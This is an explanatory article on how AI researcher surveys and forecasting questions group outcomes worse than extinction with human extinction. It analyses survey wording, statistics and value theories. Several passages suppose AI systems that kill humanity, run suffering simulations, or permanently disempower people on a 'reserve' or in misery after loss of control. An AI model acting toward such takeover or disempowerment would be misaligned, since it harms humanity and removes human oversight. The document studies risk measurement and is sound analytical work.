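# How AI risk surveys and forecasting questions combine outcomes worse than extinction with extinction

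## What it means for an outcome to be worse than extinction, and how a question can miss it

An outcome worse than extinction is a future that is worse overall than one in which nobody exists. Suppose that people lose control of a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system. In one possible future, the system kills everyone and later breaks down, leaving nobody on Earth. In another, people survive, or digital minds replace them, and billions of them live in misery they cannot end. Both futures are disasters, but the second may well be worse.

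People who write questions about AI risk seldom ask for separate probabilities of extinction and of outcomes worse than extinction. One long-running survey of AI researchers includes the answer option "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents who worry about lasting misery would probably use the same option as those who worry about extinction.

Separate estimates for extinction and for worse outcomes would be useful because the remedies differ. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, gave the toy example of a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, but it would cut short suffering that might otherwise last far longer. Disaster shelters, by contrast, may bring some people through a catastrophe without changing what sort of future the survivors build. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*,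 adds that a measure against one such disaster may make another more likely.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classified risks by the number of people at risk and the harm to each of them. The worst degree of harm, "terminal", grouped a person's death with conditions they would survive but could not escape, such as permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime in prison.

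Bostrom's classification of existential risks also puts a world that could be worse than extinction in the same category as worlds that are merely disappointing. He split the risks into "bangs" (sudden extinction), "crunches" (human life goes on but never develops much further), "shrieks" (an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a small part of what was possible and desirable) and "whimpers" (an advanced civilisation slowly loses whatever made it valuable). The shrieks include a world that a single uploaded human mind rules to suit itself, which Bostrom noted in passing would, in the worst case, be "worse than worthless".

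*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the categories and defined extinction as humanity ending prematurely, before it reaches something close to the greatest technological power it could have. The paper counts all intelligent life that originates on Earth as humanity, so a species that turns into something else, or hands over to worthy successors, has not gone extinct by this definition. Survey respondents and forecasters mostly use the word in its everyday sense, the death of every human being, so that sense is more useful for interpreting their numbers.

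The everyday sense of extinction leaves open what happens afterwards, though. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a forum post on how these terms overlap, includes the case of an AI that wipes out humanity and then runs huge numbers of simulations of sentient beings. That future could be far worse than an empty one. A "yes" answer to a question only about extinction can therefore include some of the worst futures.

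Besides extinction, the 2013 scheme has three classes in which humanity survives for some time but its prospects fail: permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Flawed realization comes closest to the miserable future above, but Bostrom explains "dismally" flawed as achieving only a small part of the value that was available, which does not require the value to be negative. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. He describes dystopia as a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value", which does not require negative value either.

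Bostrom's 2013 grid ranks severity from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. In a footnote, he notes that on some theories of value there are states much worse than death or nonexistence, so one could extend the axis to "hellish" severity, but he then sets the possibility aside. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that Bostrom put no actual outcome under that heading, and they supply one, a "global hellscape".

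An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, permanent collapse or a permanent bad state. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explores a family of definitions that count any event roughly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. The words "or worse" include futures worse than extinction but don't put them in a separate category. One of the definitions she considers is the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where that value is whatever would disappear if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. Immediate extinction loses 100 percent on this measure, so a future worse than extinction has to lose more than 100 percent, a figure that survey respondents seem unlikely to give.

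### Why an s-risk is something else

Researchers who worry mainly about suffering objected early on to grouping these outcomes together. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Gloor called Bostrom's original definition of existential risk unfortunate because it combines events that lead to vast suffering with events that lead to extinction. They wanted a separate term, "suffering risk" or "s-risk", for the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

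Daniel's 2017 definition of an s-risk required intense suffering on a cosmic scale, far more than has occurred in Earth's whole history. The Center on Long-Term Risk now prefers suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. Gloor explained the change in a comment under *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*. Under the older wording, a galaxy-wide utopia whose citizens get occasional headaches could count as an s-risk, and readers took this to mean that somebody wanted to prevent the utopia.

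With either wording, an s-risk concerns the amount of suffering in a future, but whether that future is worse than extinction depends on the balance of everything in it. Althaus and Gloor describe a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. The suffering is astronomical, but there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. Daniel gives a harder case, a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness.

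A little arithmetic shows where people will part ways over these examples. Sotala and Gloor use a simplified scale on which a mostly happy life counts +1, never existing counts 0 and a mostly unhappy life counts −1. Let the unhappy life count −*w* instead, where *w* is the number of happy lives it takes to make up for one unhappy life. If a share *p* of all lives is unhappy, the average value of a life is

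(1 − *p*) − *wp*,

and this falls below zero, the value of nobody existing, once *w* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. For Daniel's universe, if lives are spread evenly through it, the threshold is 3. Someone who thinks two happy lives make up for one unhappy life will prefer that universe to an empty one, and someone who says five will prefer the empty one. In the example from Althaus and Gloor the threshold is ten billion. Some people hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, and for them no finite *w* will do. Two people can thus agree on every fact about a future, agree that it is an s-risk come true, and still disagree about whether extinction would have been better.

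Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of suffering outcome. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", a fraction of the population, perhaps a small one, suffers terribly at some point, and the population is so large that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a "net suffering outcome", the unhappy outnumber the happy at some point. In a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", the unhappy outnumber the happy over all the lives that will ever be lived. Only the third kind is worse than extinction on their simple scale, because in the other two a bad period can still be followed by a longer good one.

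An outcome can also be worse than extinction without involving suffering on an astronomical scale. Bostrom describes a small human population that "ekes out a miserable existence" in a wrecked ecosystem. If those lives are bad enough, a few thousand people living that way for a few centuries would be worse than nobody living at all. The EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* page covers outcomes that meet both conditions, where the suffering is vast and also outweighs everything good. It defines such a catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's potential and also creates negative value on an astronomical scale.

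### Where extinction sits on a scale of value

The discussion so far has used extinction as the zero point, which people also dispute. Greaves calls it controversial whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or even bad at all.

Classical utilitarians add up the happiness in all lives and subtract the suffering. They consider extinction an immense loss if the future would have been mostly happy, but a good thing if it would have held more suffering than happiness. Some of them think early human extinction would be good because of what humans do to other animals.

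Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. An empty future contains no suffering, so these views rank it fairly high, above many populated futures.

On person-affecting views, what matters is how things go for particular people, and adding a happy person to the world is neutral. Extinction is then bad mainly for those alive when it happens, while a future full of newly created miserable people can still be very bad. Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar conclusion in *What's wrong with human extinction?* using contractualism, which judges acts by what individuals could reasonably object to. On this account, the admissible reasons against extinction are the pain, death and psychological trauma it causes people.

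A fourth group holds that human survival matters in itself. Frick, in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), considers the idea that humanity has final value (value for its own sake) and that sustaining humanity is the fitting response to that value. People who believe this count survival as a good that can offset misery, so they will judge fewer futures with humans in them to be worse than extinction.

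In 2002, Bostrom acknowledged that his definition of a "bang" implicitly assumes that it is not worse to be alive. Most people who write survey questions make the same assumption without stating it when they put extinction at the bad end of a list of answers.

### Three ways a wording can lose these outcomes

A researcher might think there is a 4 percent chance that AI leaves no humans alive, and a further 1 percent chance that it leaves people alive in misery worse than extinction. The survey or forecasting question they answer determines whether others learn about the 1 percent.

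A question's wording may group outcomes worse than extinction with extinction. A hypothetical survey asks, "How likely is it that AI causes human extinction or something equally bad?" and a researcher answers 5 percent. If a journalist reports this as a 5 percent chance of extinction, the report leaves out the miserable futures that the question also covered.

A question's wording may leave out outcomes worse than extinction, as in "Will AI kill all humans by 2100?" If a researcher answers 4 percent, the 96 percent for "no" includes futures in which people survive in misery, along with every future in which things go well. The wording is most misleading when a reader takes "no" to mean "safe".

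A question may also be so vague that respondents differ on which outcomes it covers, as in "How likely is AI to be a catastrophe for humanity?" Three people who share the researcher's beliefs could answer 4 percent, 5 percent or something higher, depending on whether they count only extinction, add the lasting misery, or also include disasters from which humanity recovers. Technical terms such as "existential catastrophe" do not always solve this. Ord allows for dystopias that the people inside them want, such as a world that forever fails to recognise some serious form of harm, and respondents could easily disagree about whether that is an existential catastrophe.

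Specialists also conflate existential risk with extinction. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical. His definition of existential risk includes stagnation, flawed futures and ruin as well as extinction, but both figures in the supporting footnote are for extinction alone. One is the median estimate from an informal poll, mostly of academic experts, which put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent. The other comes from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed an extinction rate of 0.1 percent a year, or about 9.5 percent over a century.

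### Surveys, forecasting questions and averages

These numbers come mostly from probability surveys and forecasting questions. In a probability survey, organisers ask a chosen group of people how likely they think an event is and publish a summary of the answers. Respondents can interpret the answer options as they like, and usually nobody checks the answers against what happens. A forecasting question has a deadline and resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding afterwards whether the answer was yes or no. People enter probabilities on a website or trade on the answer, and the site scores or pays them once the result is known.

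Forecasting questions need resolution criteria, so their writers tend to choose outcomes that can be counted. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that the criteria for extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive, whereas identifying a flawed or ruined future requires a value judgment. A question about a death toll can be resolved fairly easily, but a question about an outcome "worse than nobody existing" must also name a judge or a measurable proxy. Forecasting questions will therefore probably omit these outcomes more often than surveys, which don't have to be resolved and are more likely to combine them with extinction or leave the distinction unclear.

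The result also depends on whether a survey reports the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 40 and 90 percent. The median is 2 percent, but the mean is about 16 percent because the two very worried people raise it a lot and have little effect on the median. Both figures are valid, but the median describes a middling respondent, while the mean also reflects how far the worried ones are from the rest. When most people think an outcome is very unlikely, the median may not reflect the worried respondents at all. If five of the nine had answered 0, the median would be 0 whatever the other four answered.

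Subtracting the median answer for extinction from the median answer to a combined question does not generally give the median answer for lasting misery. Suppose three respondents put extinction at 1, 2 and 5 percent and lasting misery at 0, 6 and 0 percent, in the same order. Their answers to a combined question would be 1, 8 and 5 percent. The combined median is 5 percent and the extinction median is 2 percent, a difference of 3 percentage points, but the median for misery is 0. Subtracting the means does give the correct mean for misery, 2 percent, provided that the same people answered both questions and gave consistent answers.

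## The "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" option in surveys of AI researchers

The answer option "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and divide 100 percent among five kinds of impact to show how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run".

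AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the full question and the average answers from 2022, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the averages from 2023.

| Option | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% |
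| On balance bad | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 14% | 9% |

Because the probabilities must add up to 100 percent, a respondent who sees some chance of a future worse than extinction has to assign it to one of the options, most naturally "extremely bad." The answers are also conditional on HLMI arriving, whenever that is, and set no deadline for the consequences. A newspaper that reports a 5 percent answer as a 5 percent chance of extinction this century drops the condition, adds a deadline, and narrows the outcome to extinction.

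### The questionnaire of 2012 and 2013

Most of the wording is older than ESPAI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Its last substantive question has nearly the same text as ESPAI's and the same five grades, but only the lowest grade had an explanation in brackets, "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Its HLMI was also easier to reach, since it only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

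| Group | Replies | Mean for the lowest option |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, Thessaloniki | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, Oxford | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% |

The Oxford conference-goers strongly influenced the overall figure of 18 percent, because they supplied more than four in ten of the replies and were the most worried. The Greek association and the most-cited authors had much lower means, but supplied only 55 replies between them. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups were drawn, so people in those groups knew who was asking. Some sceptics also declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki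 and a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he would not think of answering such a biased questionnaire.

The questionnaire defined HLMI but not "existential catastrophe". A respondent who had read Bostrom's papers could have counted a permanent dystopia as one, while someone new to the term may well have thought of human extinction. Nobody can now tell how many of the 170 respondents understood it each way.

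The paper's abstract merges the answers further. It puts the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at about one in three, which is the sum of 18 percent for the lowest option and 13 percent for "on balance bad". Someone who reads only the abstract cannot tell how much of that chance is for existential catastrophe and how much is for a less severe outcome.

ESPAI kept the five options, replaced "existential catastrophe" with "e.g. human extinction", and added an example to the top option. The new wording probably helped respondents who didn't know the technical term. It also removed the only phrase in the question that those who knew the term would have read as including bad futures with survivors.

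### The lowest option from 2016 to 2023

The median answer for the "extremely bad" option was 5 percent in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the two later surveys. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2022 survey had 738, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six venues. The five-option question received 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023.

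The median probability given to the "extremely bad" option was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who gave the option at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median did not change because so many people choose round numbers. In 2023, about 42 percent of respondents gave the option less than 5 percent and 38 percent gave it 10 percent or more. The remaining fifth were in between, most of them presumably at exactly 5 percent, and the median respondent was among them. In 2022, the median would have been 10 percent if another two or three respondents in every hundred had answered 10 percent or more.

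The cause of the fall in the mean is unclear. Grace and colleagues checked whether the four new venues had changed the results, and found that the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. The 2022 averages are slightly less reliable because 27 percent of the people who started that survey didn't finish it, compared with 5 percent in 2023.

Respondents' answers vary more than the median suggests. AI Impacts found that the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50 percent chance rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues) reported that one in ten of the 2023 respondents gave this outcome at least a 25 percent chance. Of the 2023 respondents, 64 percent put some probability on both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Nearly half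 of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

A separate team had used almost the same options in a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). They wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 (20 percent) replied. They also went back to the people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. Across both groups, 373 people answered the question on long-run impact, and the median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2 percent.

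A different definition of the technology might explain the lower figure. The newly contacted authors read about "human-level" machines that together can do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human, which is a lower bar than ESPAI's "every task". But the people resurveyed from 2016 got the old definition, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in how good the two groups expected the overall impact to be. Because so many answers are small round numbers, a modest change in who replies can also move the median from 5 to 2 percent.

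AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024, and its *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists those results as "coming soon". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a betting question on whether the next median will exceed 5 percent. In late March 2026 the survey results were still not out, and the question's creator was extending its deadline to wait for them.

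Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could hold this policy view out of fear of extinction, lasting misery, or something much milder.

### Who answers

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 92 percent of them. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15 percent of the people at those addresses answered at least one question. The 2022 survey had a response rate of 17 percent. For comparison, AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 percent and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10 percent.

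People who fear AI may be more willing to take a survey about it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents $50 and by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Some groups replied less often: women took part at about 66 percent of the base rate, and authors with more than 1,000 citations at 69 percent. Seniority made little difference to the answers, except among people with 20 or more years in their field. In that group, 48 percent gave the "extremely bad" option at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 57.8 percent of the whole sample and 59 percent of those with more than 1,000 citations. Only 10.3 percent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a strong prior worry about AI cannot have been a large part of the sample.

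The figures probably reflect fairly well what published AI researchers would write next to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", but what they meant by it is much less certain.

### An option with no floor

The "extremely bad" option covers extinction and everything worse. It includes both a painless end to humanity and a thousand years of inescapable torment for billions of people, and a percentage point of probability assigned to either adds the same amount to the total for that option.

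It is also unclear how bad an outcome must be to count as "extremely bad". One respondent may put a war that kills two billion people, or a world dictatorship that lasts for centuries, in this category, while another may call the same event "on balance bad" because humanity eventually recovers. The "extremely bad" option can therefore include outcomes milder than extinction as well as worse ones, and the total probability doesn't show how much respondents assigned to each.

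On paper the scale is symmetrical, with two good grades, two bad ones and a neutral one in the middle. Measured from extinction it is lopsided. For someone who regards extinction as a very great loss, the first four options all sort futures that are better than extinction, and extinction shares the fifth with whatever is beneath it. (The top option has no ceiling, so a pleasant world and a paradise share a place too.)

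The missing floor matters most when somebody turns the five answers into a single score. Zhang and colleagues did this by counting "more or less neutral" as 0 and "on balance good" as 1, and got an average of 0.59 for 2019 and 0.52 for 2016. If the steps are even, "extremely good" counts 2 and "extremely bad" counts −2. The same sum for ESPAI's 2023 means is

2 × 0.23 + 0.29 − 0.18 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.39,

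which looks mildly optimistic. Now let the lowest option count −*x* instead, and leave the other scores alone. The total becomes 0.57 − 0.09*x*, and it falls below zero once *x* is greater than about 6.3. It does not take much to get there. If nine tenths of the probability in the lowest option is for extinction, at −2, and one tenth is for futures that count −50, the average for the option is −6.8. The researchers' answers are the same as before, but the total is now slightly negative.

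Whether −50 is a sensible score for such a future is a question of values, and people disagree widely about it. Using even steps means assuming, without argument, that nothing in the lowest option is worse than −2.

### One example

Extinction is the only example given in the option. Some respondents will count any outcome that is about as bad, while others will estimate only the chance that everyone dies. A respondent who finds extinction far-fetched may write 0 without considering futures in which people survive in misery.

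Using human extinction as the example also assumes a disputed value judgment. Someone with a suffering-focused view might not call extinction extremely bad unprompted, but the wording puts it in the worst category, alongside futures they consider far worse.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes that one of its main limitations is that it is not entirely clear which extremely bad outcomes the experts imagine. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and her impression is that AI researchers commonly express more concern about those other risks. However, AI Impacts had earlier guessed that much of the lowest option refers to disasters on the level of extinction, because separate questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had produced similar medians. The two views are compatible, since a disaster on the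 level of extinction can still leave survivors.

ESPAI cannot directly show how strongly one example steers people, because all participants saw the same wording of the five options. It did include a small test on another question, about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. All respondents to that question saw four examples of such research, and a random half of the 2023 respondents saw a fifth, on biases in AI. Grace and colleagues reported that the extra example made no significant difference among the 1,329 people who answered.

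That is mildly reassuring, but adding a fifth example to four is a small change. The lowest option has only one example, so swapping "human extinction" for something like "permanent mass suffering" could have a much larger effect. The older questionnaire labeled this option "existential catastrophe". In 2013, the most-cited authors gave it a mean of 8 percent, close to the 9 percent of 2023. This is weak evidence that the label makes no difference, because only 29 of them replied, and the survey was ten years older and defined HLMI differently.

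### The impact "on humanity"

The question is about the impact of HLMI on humanity, so a careful respondent will leave out effects on nonhumans. Suppose that HLMI makes human life wonderful by running billions of digital minds that can suffer and cannot escape. The respondent would then count a future with more misery than happiness, possibly one worse than extinction, towards the probability of "extremely good", the highest option. The same could happen if richer humans farm far more animals in bad conditions.

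If humanity dies out, the lowest option applies whether what follows is an empty planet or a galaxy of suffering simulations. The survey also does not specify whether uploaded human minds count as humanity.

Some respondents will read the phrase less strictly. Someone who cares about animals or digital minds may consider a world full of their suffering morally bad for humanity too, and rate it accordingly. This is another difference between respondents that can't be seen in the figures.

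Two other phrases in the question, "overall" and "in the long run", do help, because they make the question about the future as a whole, as any comparison with extinction must be. Respondents who take these words seriously should not put a dreadful century followed by a long recovery in the lowest option.

### Three respondents and one average

Suppose Anna sees a 5 percent chance of extinction from HLMI and no chance of lasting mass suffering, while Ben puts extinction at 2 percent and lasting mass suffering at 3 percent. Both write 5 percent next to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", so no one can tell from these answers that they fear different outcomes.

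Clara has the same beliefs as Ben but gives a different answer. She reads the example, human extinction, as the definition of the lowest option, so she gives that option 2 percent and adds her other 3 percent to "on balance bad".

The three respondents' answers average 4 percent. On average, they give extinction a probability of 3 percent and lasting mass suffering 2 percent, for a total of 5 percent. The published figure would match neither the extinction probability nor the total, and readers could not use it to work out the probability of lasting mass suffering. With 2,704 respondents, the average is more precise, but it still combines answers based on different readings of the option.

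### Eleven worrying scenarios

ESPAI has one question that does include bad futures in which people are still alive. In 2023, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. Grace and colleagues report the share who chose "substantial" or "extreme".

- Spread of false information, such as deepfakes: 86 percent
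- Manipulation of large-scale public opinion trends: 79 percent
- Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73 percent
- Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations: 73 percent
- Worsening economic inequality: 71 percent

Near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless got 47 percent. The list also included a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, and AI systems with the wrong goals reducing the human role in decisions. None of the eleven scenarios describes suffering on a vast scale. Authoritarian control is the closest to a future that people would survive but not want to live in.

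The 73 percent for authoritarian control is a share of respondents and cannot be converted into a probability. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may concern someone because it would be especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and that their results cannot separate these reasons. One researcher could reasonably tick "substantial concern" because they think it 60 percent likely that more governments will use AI for the kind of surveillance some already practise, and another because they see a 1 percent chance of a permanent worldwide regime that keeps most people in misery.

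The ranking shows the same problem. More respondents expressed serious concern about deepfakes than about an engineered plague, probably because deepfakes already exist, though few people would say they are worse. A terrible future could likewise rank near the bottom because it is improbable. The worst thing about a permanent dictatorship is how long it lasts, so the thirty-year limit makes a low ranking even more likely.

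The eleven scenarios may still be useful for studying the five-option question. AI Impacts randomly chose about half of the sample to rate them, so only this half had just read about authoritarian control and economic powerlessness when they reached the option with extinction as its example. Grace and colleagues have posted the anonymised answers, so a researcher could compare the two halves' answers for "extremely bad". A difference would suggest that the figure depends on which futures respondents have in mind. Its direction would be harder to interpret, because respondents who had just read the list might include some of those scenarios in the lowest option, or might decide that, compared with extinction, they belong one option higher.

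## The "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" question

AI Impacts also had doubts about the lowest option. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, wrote that the levels of badness in the five-option question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so she added two questions that year. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the official results page, gives the same reason, saying the team wanted to clarify what respondents meant by "extremely bad". A third version followed in 2023.

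All three versions contain the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and respondents give a single probability for it. The versions differ in what causes the outcome and by when. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
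| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Each respondent saw only one version, chosen at random. The three groups total 2,637 people, 95 percent of everyone who took the survey. The 2022 groups were far smaller, with 149 people for the first version and 162 for the second, but each version's median was the same as in the later survey, and the means (15.7 and 20.5 percent) were close.

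A minority of respondents gave very high numbers, which pulled the means far above the medians. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points for the first version, consistent with a range from 1 to 20 percent, and 29 points for the second. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little about them.

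### A part that came out larger than the whole

Catastrophe from losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI advances, so it can't be more probable than catastrophe from AI advances in general. Yet respondents gave it the higher number in both years. In 2022 AI Impacts offered two explanations. One was noise, since different people had answered the two versions. The other was the representativeness heuristic, people's habit of judging a more specific story more likely because it fits their picture of how such things happen. Grace added that the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent, so a few answers could move it from one to the other.

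Noise was a fair guess with 149 and 162 answers, but it looks much less likely with the larger groups of 2023. The two means were 3.2 points apart. From the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report, 23 and 26 points, the standard error of that difference (roughly, how far it would typically stray by luck) is

√(23²/1321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points.

Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. So mentioning loss of control seems to have raised the average answer by around three points, even though it narrowed the event. Wording effects of this size could distort any attempt to estimate the probability of a small part of the category by comparing differently worded questions. A researcher's whole probability for lasting misery, for example, might be less than three points.

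The mean was 1.8 points lower with the 100-year deadline, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference may be small because most respondents think the catastrophe will come within a century if it comes at all, or because they assumed a similar deadline when none was given. The deadline also fits awkwardly with the word "permanent", because people alive in 2123 could tell that humans were not extinct but could not know that a loss of power would never be reversed.

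### What "similarly" compares

Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future, with or without mass death. The question covers only disempowerment that is "similarly permanent and severe" compared with extinction. The permanence requirement is easier to interpret than the severity requirement, because extinction lasts forever and so must the disempowerment. A respondent may apply "similarly" to both words, or only to "permanent", in which case the disempowerment need only be severe by some ordinary standard. "Severe" can also refer to how much power people lose or to how bad the result is for them.

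Suppose that AI systems run the world and keep a few billion humans on a comfortable reserve. The humans are healthy and well fed and have friends and hobbies, but they will never again have a say in anything important. Their loss of power is nearly total. Yet many people would much rather live on the reserve than have everyone die, and they would consider the harm far less severe than extinction. Some respondents will therefore count this future and others will not, because the question's wording allows both readings.

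Suppose that the AI systems keep people alive in permanent misery. A respondent who thinks of severity as lost power will count this future for the same reason as the reserve. For a respondent who thinks of severity as harm, this future may be much more severe than extinction, and people don't usually call two things similarly severe when one is many times worse than the other. Most respondents would probably include the misery anyway, since it would be odd to count extinction and leave out something worse. But they would be guessing, because they can't tell from the question whether a surviving but tormented humanity belongs in their answer.

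The words "of the human species" also make it unclear whether the question covers a future in which a small group uses obedient AI to rule everyone else forever. Nearly all humans would have lost their power, but the species would not have lost control of its future, because a few of its members would have more control over it than anyone has ever had. A literal reader would exclude this future from the first version of the question, and would have stronger grounds for excluding it from the second, because nobody has failed to control an AI. Yet such a regime could be as cruel as one run by machines, and authoritarian control was among the scenarios that concerned respondents most. The question also excludes, on any reading, a future in which humans flourish while digital minds suffer.

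The 5 percent is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on the probability of an outcome worse than extinction. It may include the comfortable reserve, which most people would consider better than extinction, and it may leave out a cruel human dictatorship, which may be worse than extinction.

According to AI Impacts, the team tested its questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. Interviews like these would be an inexpensive way to learn how people understand "similarly", if the interviewer described the reserve and the two cruel regimes and asked which of them the person had counted.

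### What the close medians can show

The new questions were meant to clarify the old one. Grace and colleagues write that the close medians "might suggest" that most of the answers for the lowest option, "extremely bad", refer to extinction or similar disempowerment rather than less severe outcomes. Grace had similarly concluded in 2022 that respondents were not just "catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes".

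This is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that researchers had used the lowest option for mass unemployment or a bad decade. If they had, we would expect them to give a much lower number once the question mentioned only extinction and its near equivalents, and the median respondent did not. But the inference is only about outcomes milder than extinction. Part of the "extremely bad" answers might still be for outcomes worse than extinction.

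The medians could not have shown that anyway. Anna and Ben, who gave the five-option question the same answer for different reasons, would both answer 5 percent here too, provided Ben counts lasting mass suffering as severe disempowerment. A larger sample would not help. The extra versions of the question do not help either, because all three contain the same phrase.

The medians also make the agreement look stronger than it is. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for the lowest of the five options fell from 14 to 9 percent, while the mean for the first disempowerment question barely changed.

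By 2023, respondents were giving extinction or disempowerment a much higher average probability than "extremely bad" outcomes, which ought to be the wider category. The gap is odder because only the five-option question tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which one would expect to raise the number for catastrophe. Some respondents may, like Clara, have put their non-extinction worries under "on balance bad", which would mean that they consider permanent disempowerment much less bad than extinction. The format could also be responsible, since people who have to divide 100 points among five outcomes may give the last one less than they would if asked about it separately. The averages are consistent with either explanation or both.

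The medians may be similar partly because respondents remembered their earlier answers. AI Impacts explains that everyone in the survey answered the five-option question first and received one of the disempowerment questions near the end. Someone who had given 5 percent to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a few minutes earlier might well give 5 percent again to a question that sounded the same, without thinking through the possible futures again.

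But the same arrangement allows a better test, because the public data should contain both numbers for nearly every respondent. Suppose someone gave 10 percent to "extremely bad" and 4 percent to extinction or disempowerment. If the answers are consistent, at least some of the remaining 6 points must be for an outcome that the second question doesn't cover. An analyst could count the respondents who answered this way, as well as those whose second number is higher. The counts wouldn't show whether the first group was thinking of something milder than extinction or of something like the human dictatorship.

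AI Impacts draws a firmer conclusion from the three versions together. If one random group puts the risk within a century at 5 percent or more, and another gives the same range for the risk from loss of control, then the typical researcher presumably puts the total risk, at any time and by any route, at 5 percent or more. This argument applies only to the category as a whole, since a researcher can put the total risk at 5 percent and the risk of any one outcome in it at zero.

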